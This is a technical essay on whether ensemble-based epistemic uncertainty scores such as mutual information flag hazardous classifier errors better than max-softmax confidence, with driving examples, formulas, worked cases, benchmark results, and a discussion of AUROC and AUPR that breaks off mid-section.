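# Epistemic uncertainty and softmax confidence as predictors of hazardous misclassification

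## Hazardous errors, confidence and two kinds of uncertainty

A hazardous misclassification is a wrong prediction that can lead to harm in the system and situation where the classifier is used. To catch such predictions, engineers compute a doubt score, a number derived from the classifier's outputs and used to rank its predictions from trustworthy to suspect. The simplest doubt score uses the probability that a single neural network gives to the class it predicts. Another measures disagreement among several networks, which is taken as a sign of missing knowledge, or *epistemic uncertainty*. Many researchers expect disagreement to predict hazardous errors better than a single network's probability does, but published results conflict.

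Suppose a car's classifier labels camera images of the road ahead as "clear" or "person", and it outputs "clear" when a person is standing in the lane. Whether this error is hazardous depends on factors outside the classifier, such as the car's speed, the distance left for braking, and whether a second sensor also covers the lane. If the car is waiting at a red light, the same error may have no effect. The opposite error, outputting "person" when the road is empty, makes the car brake unnecessarily. This is mostly a nuisance, but it can be dangerous if another car is following too closely.

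Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) define these distinctions in *MTBF Model for AVs*. They call a perception error Type II when the system underestimates the risk and Type I when it overestimates it. An error is safety-relevant only if it changes the safety decision of the car's planning module. It is severe only if it can also cause a collision in the upper two of the four injury classes of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Even then, a collision occurs only in a dangerous traffic situation. Failing to detect the car in front, for example, does no harm if that car is pulling away. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, uses a similar concept, the hazardous misperception, which it ties to a sequence of camera frames in a particular scenario, such as a turn across oncoming traffic.

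A score computed from one image and the network's outputs can't account for most of this. It might still separate errors from correct predictions, which would help because the errors otherwise go undetected. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a safety model that relied on a traffic-sign classifier. When the classifier misread a speed limit, the safety model still output a fully safe state, even with the car above the true limit.

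### Softmax outputs and ensembles

A neural network classifier usually ends in a layer that produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The outputs are positive, add up to one, and depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, "clear" and "person", softmax gives "clear" 73% if its logit is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The highest probability is called the max-softmax score, and a low score indicates doubt. The calculation does not ensure that predictions made at 95% are right 95% of the time. It also has no output for "none of these", because the probabilities of the known classes always add up to one.

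An ensemble is any set of predictions for one input from several trained networks or several random passes of one network. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the method that most later work follows. Several networks, five by default, are trained on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different random order, which is enough to make the trained networks differ. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each member on its own random resample of the data, an older way to add variety, but this made performance worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks need more data than that.

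Monte Carlo dropout creates an ensemble from one network. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, the same image gives a slightly different output on every pass, and the spread of those outputs is the measure of uncertainty. The justification is Bayesian. Many settings of the weights are plausible given the training data, but computing the exact distribution over them is infeasible, so each random pass serves as a sample from an approximation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that one can equally regard the passes as an ensemble of networks that share parameters.

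Both methods add computing time. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) used 50 dropout passes per image. A single pass took 150 milliseconds, and running 50 often made the network fifty times slower, taking more than seven seconds per image on the hardware of the day. An ensemble therefore has to do noticeably better than the max-softmax score, which needs no extra computation, to justify using it in a car.

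### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give the example of a handwritten digit that lies between a 1 and a 7. Some people who write that shape mean a 1 and others mean a 7, so collecting more digits will not settle which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A classifier trained on digits should be uncertain about a picture of clothing because its training data included nothing similar.

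One way to tell these apart is to use an ensemble. For the ambiguous digit, all the members should give roughly even odds, since they learned from the same ambiguous examples. For the clothing, each member extrapolates in its own way, so the answers may diverge. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with five networks trained on one-dimensional data with two labels. Where both labels occurred for the same inputs, the softmax probabilities were close to even. For inputs between −2 and 2, the networks disagreed, and any single network's output could be confident, undecided or anything in between. Comparing the five networks therefore revealed a kind of uncertainty that could not be identified from one network's output. The usual measure of this disagreement is *mutual information*, which is high when the members are individually confident in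 different answers.

Kendall and Gal tested the distinction on real images. They trained a network to label every pixel of a road scene, using a quarter, a half and all of CamVid, a small dataset. Their epistemic measure, the variance of the logits across dropout passes, fell from 1.96 to 1.66 to 1.36 (in thousandths) as the data grew. It jumped to 11.8 when they gave the network trained on all of CamVid indoor scenes instead. Their aleatoric measure showed no trend with the amount of data, as the theory predicts. On the indoor scenes it more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, though this was a much smaller proportional rise than that of the epistemic measure. This result conflicts with their conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs, although it did stay about level in their depth-estimation experiment.

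Textbooks often describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible, because more data would remove it, and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) appears, from its title, to dispute this description.

### The max-softmax baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the unmodified highest softmax probability, without retraining or a second network, as a baseline for later methods to improve on. The paper evaluated it on two tasks. *Error detection* means ranking a classifier's wrong predictions above its right ones by a doubt score. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means ranking inputs from outside the training distribution above inputs from inside it.

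Hendrycks and Gimpel evaluated the score mainly by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly drawn pair in the right order, so guessing gives 50%. On error detection, the AUROC was 97% for handwritten digits (MNIST), 93% for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), 87% for photographs in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100) and 82% for the sentiment of film reviews. Results on OOD detection varied more. The AUROC was 95% for separating the CIFAR-10 network's own test images from photographs of scenes, but only 61% for detecting words from weblogs as OOD with a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. They describe the weblog text as unusually close to the training data.

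These results came with a warning that the probability is misleading when "viewed in isolation". The CIFAR-10 network gave its wrong predictions an average probability of 80%, and the digit classifier labelled random noise as a digit with 91% average confidence. The probability still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits received even higher values. It is therefore a poor measure of confidence but fairly good for ranking predictions. For the road classifier, a 91% probability of "clear" might be alarming if ordinary empty roads get 99.9%.

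Hendrycks and Gimpel did not think their baseline was hard to beat. They added a module, trained on artificially distorted examples, that scores how well the network reconstructs its input. On distorted speech and a foreign language, this raised the average AUROC for OOD detection from 80% to 97%.

### The claim under test

The claim is that scores meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, mainly mutual information across an ensemble, flag hazardous errors better than the max-softmax score. It rests on the premises that a softmax output expresses only aleatoric uncertainty and that hazardous errors occur where the model lacks knowledge.

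Many researchers have asserted that softmax confidence does not capture epistemic uncertainty. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) list many such statements in an appendix to *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*. In 2017, Gal and colleagues wrote, "Deterministic models can capture aleatoric uncertainty but cannot capture epistemic uncertainty." Mukhoti and colleagues called softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, "inherently inappropriate to capture epistemic uncertainty". In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argued that softmax outputs reflect relative confidence and not true uncertainty. They show a standard network that stays highly confident in its mistakes and an uncertainty-aware network that does not. Their test images come from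 a collection assembled to expose overconfidence, so the contrast is weak evidence about ordinary errors.

Softmax probabilities depend on where an input falls relative to the borders between classes. An input near a border gets middling probabilities, which is right for a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. An input unlike anything in the training data can fall anywhere, including far inside the region for some class, where it gets a high probability for no good reason. Akhavan Attar and colleagues show two photographs to which one network gave top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified the first correctly but ranked the true label of the second 27th.

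Most of the statements in that appendix come from an earlier list by Pearce and colleagues, who collected them to question them. They argue that if softmax outputs carried no epistemic information, the max-softmax score should do no better than guessing at OOD detection. Its AUROC ranges from 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They explain this partly by the way a trained network filters for the features that separate its classes. In a network trained on digits, an image of a shirt has few of the strokes that distinguish the classes, so it tends to produce weak or oddly combined activations in the last layer, and these tend to give flatter probabilities. The claim that softmax confidence "cannot capture" epistemic uncertainty is therefore too strong for the conditions their evidence covers, which are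 standard image benchmarks with little aleatoric uncertainty and no deliberately deceptive inputs.

The premise about where dangerous errors occur has received less scrutiny. Kendall and Gal open with the fatal crash of an assisted-driving car in May 2016, in which, by their account, the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that assigning high uncertainty to that prediction might have averted the disaster. They conclude that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty in particular, to detect situations absent from the training data. Some of their results support this. In one example, their depth model had higher epistemic uncertainty about humans, who were rare in its training set. But they also found that aleatoric uncertainty was concentrated at the edges of objects and on things far from the camera, which would include a distant pedestrian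 half hidden by a parked van. Missing that pedestrian would be as dangerous as missing a trailer, and it could happen even if the training data included similar scenes.

### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions about a prediction as one: whether it is wrong, whether the input is unfamiliar, and whether an error would do harm. For the road classifier, the answers occur in various combinations.

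| Image and output | Wrong? | Unfamiliar input? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at dusk, half hidden, a common sight in training; "clear" | Yes | No | Yes, at speed |
| Empty road under snow, absent from training; "clear" | No | Yes | No |
| Shadow on a quiet road; "person" | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Person in a carnival costume; "clear" | Yes | Yes | Yes, at speed |

Error detection concerns only the "Wrong?" column, and OOD detection only the "Unfamiliar input?" column. An OOD detector that flags the snow-covered road is therefore correct, even though the car stops unnecessarily. In *selective prediction*, a score is used to make the model abstain on the inputs it is most uncertain about, and the car slows down or hands over to the driver. The measure of success is how few errors remain among the predictions the model does make. Kendall and Gal did something similar when they discarded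 the most uncertain pixels and measured precision on the rest. Precision rose as they discarded more. The curves for a model with only aleatoric uncertainty and a model with only epistemic uncertainty were very similar, which is not what one would expect from the claim under test.

Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and monitors for model errors catch different failures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested both on an aircraft-landing vision system that made errors on about 20% of the images. Combining monitors gave nearly the sum of their separate gains, so they caught few of the same failures. The monitor for model errors worked well on ordinary images, where it made fewer needless rejections than the others, but it was much less effective on corrupted images. False alarms offset much of the benefit throughout.

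Neither kind of monitor addresses harm. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) does, by training a monitor to predict when a detector will miss a person, instead of predicting general unfamiliarity or average loss. The harm from such a miss also depends on where it happens. In the simulations of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of perception failure did more damage on open road than at intersections when the car was driving fast, and the reverse when it was driving slowly. Harm also depends on how the rest of the system handles perception errors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) examined 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which faulty perception had led to safety violations. Replacing the raw perception output with a cautious choice from a range of possible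 states kept the car safe in 73% of them.

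## What each score computes and which should rank errors best

The scores in this comparison all combine class probabilities, but in different ways, so the choice of score can change which of two images ranks as more doubtful.

### The formulas

Let pₘ(k) be the probability that member m of an ensemble gives to class k, and let M be the number of members. A single network has only one set of probabilities, p(k), and its max-softmax score is the largest of them:

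max-softmax score = maxₖ p(k)

An ensemble's prediction, q, is the average of its members' probabilities, and the averaged top-class probability is the largest value in that average:

q(k) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k)

averaged top-class probability = maxₖ q(k)

One minus either score serves as the doubt score.

The remaining scores use Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the highest value for two classes is ln 2, or 0.693. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report entropy in bits, each equal to 0.693 nats.

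predictive entropy = H(q)

expected entropy = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

mutual information = H(q) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Researchers usually interpret these formulas by assuming that one member has the right probabilities. If we knew which one, only its entropy would remain. Because we don't, the expected entropy averages the entropies of all members, and this average represents aleatoric uncertainty. The rest of the predictive entropy comes from not knowing which member to trust, so researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

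Mutual information is also the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the members' predicted probabilities from their mean, where each member's divergence is Σₖ pₘ(k) ln [pₘ(k)/q(k)]. It is zero when all members give identical probabilities. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) set out these formulas for finite ensembles in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They warn that the five to ten members of a typical deep ensemble give a coarse approximation, which particularly affects the epistemic estimate.

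*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) explains that predictive entropy cannot show where uncertainty comes from. An ensemble's averaged prediction can be flat because every member gives flat probabilities or because the members are confident in different classes. The paper therefore uses measures of spread, such as mutual information, to find the source. Knowing the source helps in deciding whether to collect more data, but it is less obvious that it helps in deciding which predictions to distrust.

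For a single network, M is 1 and q equals p, so mutual information is zero for every input. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise notes that a single probabilistic model gives its predicted distribution as exact, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty. This zero follows from the formula and does not contradict the finding of Pearce and colleagues that a single network's top probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs.

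### Three inputs worked by hand

Suppose a two-member ensemble labels three road images as "clear" or "person". Entropies are in nats.

| Input | Member 1 (clear / person) | Member 2 (clear / person) | Averaged top-class probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.647 | 0.423 | 0.224 |
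| C | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

For B, the averaged prediction is 0.65 for "clear" and 0.35 for "person", and its entropy is 0.647. The members' entropies are 0.199 and 0.647, with a mean of 0.423. Subtracting this mean from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives the mutual information, 0.224.

The ensemble outputs "clear" for all three images. If its averaged probabilities are accurate, that output is wrong for 45% of images like A, 35% of images like B and 1% of images like C. The averaged top-class probability therefore ranks A as most doubtful, then B, then C, and predictive entropy gives the same order. Mutual information ranks B first and gives A and C the same score, even though the ensemble's averaged probability for "clear" is 55% on A and 99% on C.

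Suppose C does show a person, so both members are wrong. The averaged top-class probability and the predictive entropy both rank C as the safest of the three, and its mutual information is zero. No other formula applied to these outputs could do better, because it would give the same score to an empty road with the same outputs.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

The scores can conflict, as the example shows. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) offers a way to choose between them. It derives uncertainty measures from a scoring rule, a function that assigns a penalty, or loss, to a prediction once the true class is known. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

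If the true class probabilities were known, the expected loss of a prediction would split into two parts. One part remains even for someone who predicts the true probabilities. The other is the excess loss from predicting something else. In practice the true probabilities are unknown, so Hofman and colleagues let each member of the ensemble stand in for them in turn and average the results:

- Total uncertainty is the average loss from predicting q when the labels follow pₘ.
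- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average loss from predicting pₘ when the labels follow pₘ.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is the loss one would expect to save by learning which member is right.

The choice of loss determines the measure. The log loss, −ln q(y) for true class y, produces predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information. The Brier loss, which adds up squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, produces a second set. The zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, produces a third. Writing k* for the class that the ensemble predicts, the zero-one measures are:

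total = 1 − maxₖ q(k)

aleatoric = (1/M) Σₘ [1 − maxₖ pₘ(k)]

epistemic = (1/M) Σₘ [maxₖ pₘ(k) − pₘ(k*)]

Total uncertainty under zero-one loss is thus one minus the top-class probability of the averaged prediction, which is 0.35 for input B. If member 1 is right, the best answer is "clear", which is wrong 5% of the time. If member 2 is right, the best answer is "person", which is wrong 35% of the time. The average of these error rates, 0.20, is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the average reduction in error from learning which member is right. Learning that it is member 1 would not reduce the error, since the ensemble already predicts "clear". Learning that it is member 2 would allow a switch from "clear" to "person", raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.35 to 0.65. The average gain is therefore 0.15, which adds to the aleatoric 0.20 to give the total of 0.35.

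This shows that the top-class probability of the averaged prediction already reflects disagreement between members. For B, the members' own top probabilities average 0.80, but the averaged prediction's top probability is only 0.65. The gap of 0.15 is the epistemic part. Softmax confidence computed from an ensemble therefore reflects epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty.

### Why the order should follow expected error

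Hofman and colleagues judge a score for selective prediction by the area under the loss-rejection curve, where a lower area is better. This area is the mean loss on accepted predictions, averaged over every possible share of accepted inputs. With zero-one loss, the mean loss is the error rate and the area is the AURC.

They prove that ordering the inputs by expected loss, lowest first, gives the smallest expected area. Let cⱼ be the expected loss of the input in position j out of n. If the system accepts the first k inputs, the mean loss is (c₁ + … + cₖ)/k. Averaging this over all k from 1 to n gives the area, up to a small approximation. The input in position j contributes to every accepted set with at least j members, so across the whole sum its loss has the weight

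wⱼ = 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n

These weights fall as j rises. A standard result, the rearrangement inequality, states that a sum of products is smallest when the largest weights go with the smallest values, so the smallest losses must come first. (The paper's definition sorts the inputs the other way round, which appears to be a slip, since the proof requires the least doubtful input first.)

If the system accepts predictions for the three road images in the order C, B, A, the error rates after one, two and three predictions are 1%, 18% and 27%, which average 15.3%. Mutual information ranks B last but ties A and C. The average is 17.0% if the system accepts C first and 31.7% if it accepts A first.

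The true expected loss of each prediction is unknown, so Hofman and colleagues substitute the ensemble's estimate of it, which is the total uncertainty computed with the task's loss. If the task is to avoid errors, the score should be one minus the averaged top-class probability. By this argument, mutual information is flawed because it leaves out the aleatoric part of the expected loss and measures the remaining part in log loss instead of errors.

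Predictive entropy has only the second fault, which the road example can't show. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), an earlier preprint of the same work, notes that all the total-uncertainty measures give the same order with two classes. With a third class, "vehicle", the orders can differ. An averaged prediction of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 has an entropy of 0.693 and an expected error of 50%. A prediction of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 has a higher entropy, 1.00, but a lower expected error, 45%.

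The claim under test is about flagging errors, which a rejection curve measures directly. Hofman and colleagues call it questionable to evaluate epistemic measures with rejection curves, because those measures are not designed for that task. Their objection would be fair if the aim were to find out how well mutual information measures ignorance.

### The test on forest data

Hofman and colleagues tested the argument on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land from cartographic variables. Their ensemble was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, with 20 trees of at most five levels each. They trained on 70% of the data, ranked 10,000 random test inputs by each score, and repeated the procedure three times. They did the same with the Poker Hand dataset, using trees up to 20 levels deep. The table gives the area under the loss-rejection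 curve with zero-one loss.

| Score used to reject predictions | Covertype | Poker Hand |
|---|---|---|
| One minus averaged top-class probability | 0.204 | 0.156 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Aleatoric part, zero-one loss | 0.225 | 0.236 |
| Expected entropy | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| Epistemic part, zero-one loss | 0.233 | 0.193 |
| Mutual information | 0.276 | 0.224 |

The averaged top-class probability had the lowest area on both datasets. The area for mutual information was 35% larger on Covertype and 44% larger on Poker Hand. The Covertype gap was 0.072, with standard deviations across runs of 0.004 and 0.011. Poker Hand varied more between runs, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.027. All the scores came from the same forest and ranked the same predictions, so differences in accuracy can't explain the gaps.

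Disagreement between trees still helped rank errors. On Poker Hand, ranking by the aleatoric part alone gave an area of 0.236, and adding the epistemic part reduced it to 0.156. Deep trees can fit their training data closely, so each tree is probably overconfident, and comparing the trees reveals uncertainty that no single tree's predictions show. The results support including disagreement in the score but count against using it alone.

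The broader claim, that the uncertainty measure should match the task's loss, has weaker support. Under log loss, the Brier-based total did about as well as predictive entropy on the Covertype predictions (0.915 against 0.916). Under Brier loss, the averaged top-class probability did about as well as the matching measure (0.356 against 0.358). Matching had a clear advantage only under zero-one loss, the relevant loss for detecting errors.

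These are random forests on tabular data, and neural networks on images may behave differently. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Hofman and colleagues found little difference between the total-uncertainty measures, because the two most probable classes together held 98.9% of the probability on average. An image benchmark like this can hardly distinguish predictive entropy from averaged top-class probability, but it can still distinguish both from mutual information, because two classes are enough to reverse the order of A and B. Hofman and colleagues also found that mutual information did best among the epistemic measures for OOD detection.

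### Where the argument can fail

The proof applies to the true expected loss of each prediction, which the ensemble only estimates. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that the ordering is optimal only if the uncertainty values reflect the expected loss on each input, and that a poor ensemble makes the ranking less accurate. They recommend building better ensembles. Another question is whether mutual information becomes the better score when the ensemble is poor.

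Uniform overconfidence does not harm the ranking, because only the order of the scores matters. If images like C were wrong 10% of the time instead of 1%, and images like B 40% instead of 35%, the averaged top-class probability would still rank A, B and C correctly.

The order fails when the ensemble underestimates its error rate on some kinds of input more than on others. Suppose it misclassified 50% of past images with B's pattern of outputs and 45% of images like A, the rate it predicted for A. B should then rank above A, as it does under mutual information. In general, disagreement adds information if, among inputs with the same averaged top-class probability, those with more disagreement are misclassified more often. This is plausible for small ensembles, because if two members give very different answers, a third might give yet another, which would make the average of the two an unreliable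 estimate.

Even then, a score that combined mutual information with the averaged top-class probability would be better than mutual information alone, which would still rank A and C equally. The size of any such benefit depends on how well real ensembles represent missing knowledge, which the proof can't show. The proof also takes the loss as given, and under zero-one loss a missed person and a needless stop count as equally bad.

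### The criticism of mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues make the more basic objection that mutual information does not measure ignorance. They list properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and check whether mutual information has them. For two classes, they represent an ensemble as a distribution over the possible probabilities of one class, which allows for infinitely many members.

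Wimmer and colleagues hold that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, which they represent by a uniform distribution, with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Predictive entropy is then at its maximum of 1 bit, but only 0.28 bits of that is mutual information, and the other 0.72 bits are expected entropy. Mutual information reaches its own maximum of 1 bit when half the members are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. That situation reflects some knowledge, because it narrows the possible probabilities to two, 0 and 1. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance.

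They also criticise predictive entropy for giving the same value in both situations, because it depends only on the averaged prediction. This isn't a problem for error detection, because the average is 50% for each class in both cases. Any prediction therefore has an even chance of being wrong, and the two cases should rank equally.

Epistemic uncertainty should also depend only on how widely the members' probabilities spread, not on where they lie. Mutual information lacks this property, with serious consequences for error detection. Suppose two members give one image probabilities of 0.47 and 0.57 for "clear", and give another 0.89 and 0.99. The members differ by 0.10 in both cases. They disagree about the first image's label, and the expected error is 48%. They agree about the second's, and the expected error is 6%. Mutual information is 0.005 nats for the first image and 0.026 for the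 second, so it scores the much safer prediction as about five times more uncertain.

Their objection that mutual information can fall when the members spread out more widely around the same average appears to be mistaken. In their example, the average also changes, from 0.70 to 0.50. Hofman and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, later showed that an epistemic measure derived from a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the log loss, cannot fall in this way. Entropy is a concave function, so spreading the members out lowers their mean entropy while the entropy of the average stays the same. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) still repeats the original claim. It also says that no single measure has all the listed properties, which is true if a wider spread must always raise the score. The half-and-half split has the same average as the uniform distribution but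 a wider spread, so it would have to score higher than complete ignorance, which is supposed to score highest.

Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that total uncertainty should be a sum of the two parts. The expected entropy depends on what the ensemble members have learned, so it is only an estimate of the true aleatoric uncertainty, and a poor one when data are scarce. They trained ten-member ensembles on increasing shares of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, from 1% to 100%. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise toward its true value, but in three of four cases it started high and fell.

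In another experiment, Wimmer and colleagues shrank the images, some to only 3 by 3 pixels, which made accuracy plummet. Expected entropy rose, but mutual information stayed almost constant and very low, except for one method on MNIST. They had expected some increase in mutual information, but one would also expect a low value if the ensemble members had correctly learned that such images are ambiguous. These results are averages over test sets, not rankings of individual predictions, but they show that an ensemble can make many more errors with hardly any change in its mutual information, as with input A.

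The split between the two parts also depended on the method. When the researchers showed irregular polygons to classifiers they had trained on rectangles, both parts rose for a deep ensemble. For a Laplace approximation, which samples networks from a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network, almost all of the increase was in the epistemic part.

### Replies to the criticism

One response is to look for a better epistemic measure. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) extends the list of desirable properties and proposes measures based on variance. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With squared loss, the epistemic part is the variance of the members' probabilities for that class. This is 0.0025 both for the pair 0.47 and 0.57 and for the pair 0.89 and 0.99, so the measure no longer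 depends on where the probabilities lie. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports that this measure has most of the listed properties. But it is not highest under complete ignorance, since a half-and-half split between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25 and the uniform distribution only 0.083. There is still no consensus on which measure to use, according to *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024).

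None of these proposals would change the ranking of input A. Almost everyone accepts that epistemic uncertainty must be zero when all members give the same probabilities, and mutual information meets this requirement. Any measure that meets it gives A and C the same score. A better epistemic measure might therefore describe ignorance more accurately and still miss errors on ambiguous images.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reject the search for the right list of properties. They argue that uncertainty measures are consequences of two choices: the loss, and the model that engineers intend to use. They start from a quantity called subjective risk. To compute it, one draws a label from a member's predicted probabilities and penalises it according to how improbable it is under the true ones. With log loss, the average over all members splits into three terms:

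expected subjective risk = bias + mutual information + expected entropy

The bias is the KL divergence between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities, so the ensemble's outputs alone aren't enough to compute it. The bias is nearly all of the risk for input C if the image plainly shows a person, so that the true probability of "person" is 0.99. In that case the bias is 4.50 nats, the expected entropy is 0.056 and the mutual information is zero.

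This derivation explains where the standard formulas come from, but it does not show that mutual information predicts errors better. It applies only to strictly proper losses, for which reporting the true probabilities is the only optimal choice. Zero-one loss, which counts errors, is not strictly proper because any prediction with the right top class does equally well, so the theorem does not cover it.

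Alamri and colleagues also show that the role of disagreement between networks depends on which model is used. Suppose engineers train several networks and plan to install one of them in a car. Disagreement then reflects uncertainty about which network the car will get, and mutual information appears as a separate term. If they install the whole ensemble, that uncertainty disappears, and the same disagreement becomes part of the predictive entropy of the averaged prediction, which is conventionally classed as aleatoric. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so whether the term counts as "epistemic" depends on what the engineers plan to install.

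### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison of two scores computes both from the same model. Studies that compare an ensemble's mutual information with a single network's max-softmax score change both the source of the probabilities and the formula applied to them. If mutual information ranks errors better, the improvement may come from averaging the ensemble's predictions, and the same ensemble's averaged top-class probability might rank them better still.

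The two systems also make different errors. On input B, member 1 outputs "clear" with a max-softmax score of 0.95, member 2 outputs "person" with 0.65, and the ensemble outputs "clear" with 0.65. If a person is in the lane, member 2 is right and the ensemble is wrong, so a good score should rate member 2's prediction as trustworthy and flag the ensemble's. If the ensemble is more accurate overall, as ensembles often are, its remaining errors may also be harder to detect.

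Testing the epistemic score therefore requires comparing mutual information with the averaged top-class probability from the same ensemble, on the same predictions. The Covertype and Poker Hand experiments make this comparison. Kendall and Gal's precision curves were nearly the same for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but they came from separate models, so they don't provide this test.

Comparing an ensemble with a single network tests whether the ensemble is worth its extra computing time. Each system should use its best score in that comparison. If the ensemble ranks errors better, that would justify running more networks, but it would not show that mutual information is the right score to compute from them.

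The argument from expected loss also applies when a single network makes the predictions and an ensemble only monitors them. The doubt score is then one minus the ensemble's average probability for the class the single network predicted. On input B, this score is 0.65 if member 2 controls the car and predicts "person", and 0.35 if member 1 controls it and predicts "clear". Mutual information is 0.224 in both cases because it does not depend on which class was predicted.

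## How AUROC and related metrics grade a score

A metric reduces a doubt score's ranking of predictions to one number. The common metrics depend on different parts of that ranking, so two researchers who compare the same scores on the same predictions can reach opposite conclusions.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 50 of them wrong, and two scores rank the predictions from most to least doubtful. Score X puts 25 of the errors in the top 25 places and scatters the other 25 at random through the remaining 975. Score Y spreads all 50 errors evenly through the top 500 places and puts none in the bottom 500.

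### AUROC

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of errors that a score flags (the true-positive rate) against the share of correct predictions that it flags (the false-positive rate) as the flagging threshold loosens. AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct prediction.

With X, the 25 errors at the top outrank every correct prediction and the other 25 outrank half of the correct predictions on average, so the AUROC is 0.75. With Y, each error outranks the 500 correct predictions in the lower half and, on average, half of the 450 in the upper half. That is 725 of the 950 correct predictions, so the AUROC is 0.76. Both scores are "fair" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offer in a footnote and call debatable.

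A person who reviews the 50 predictions ranked most doubtful finds about 26 errors using X and about 5 using Y. If the person reviews 500, they find about 37 errors using X and all 50 errors using Y. The two scores lead to the same number of errors found at roughly 330 reviews.

AUROC does not show this because it counts every wrongly ordered pair the same, wherever the pair lies in the ranking. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives a similar pair of examples, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78, where only the second has a group of predictions with very high accuracy. AUROC also does not reflect how rare errors are. A false-positive rate of 10%, which looks small on the curve, means 95 needless reviews here, almost twice the number of errors. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that AUROC can be close to 100% even when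 an error is badly ranked.

### AUPR and the false-positive rate at 95% detection

Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and it depends heavily on the top of the ranking. With X, precision is 100% until the reviewer has found half the errors, and the AUPR is about 0.56. The other half of the errors, which X scatters, contributes only 0.06 of that. With Y, precision stays at 10%, so the AUPR is 0.10.

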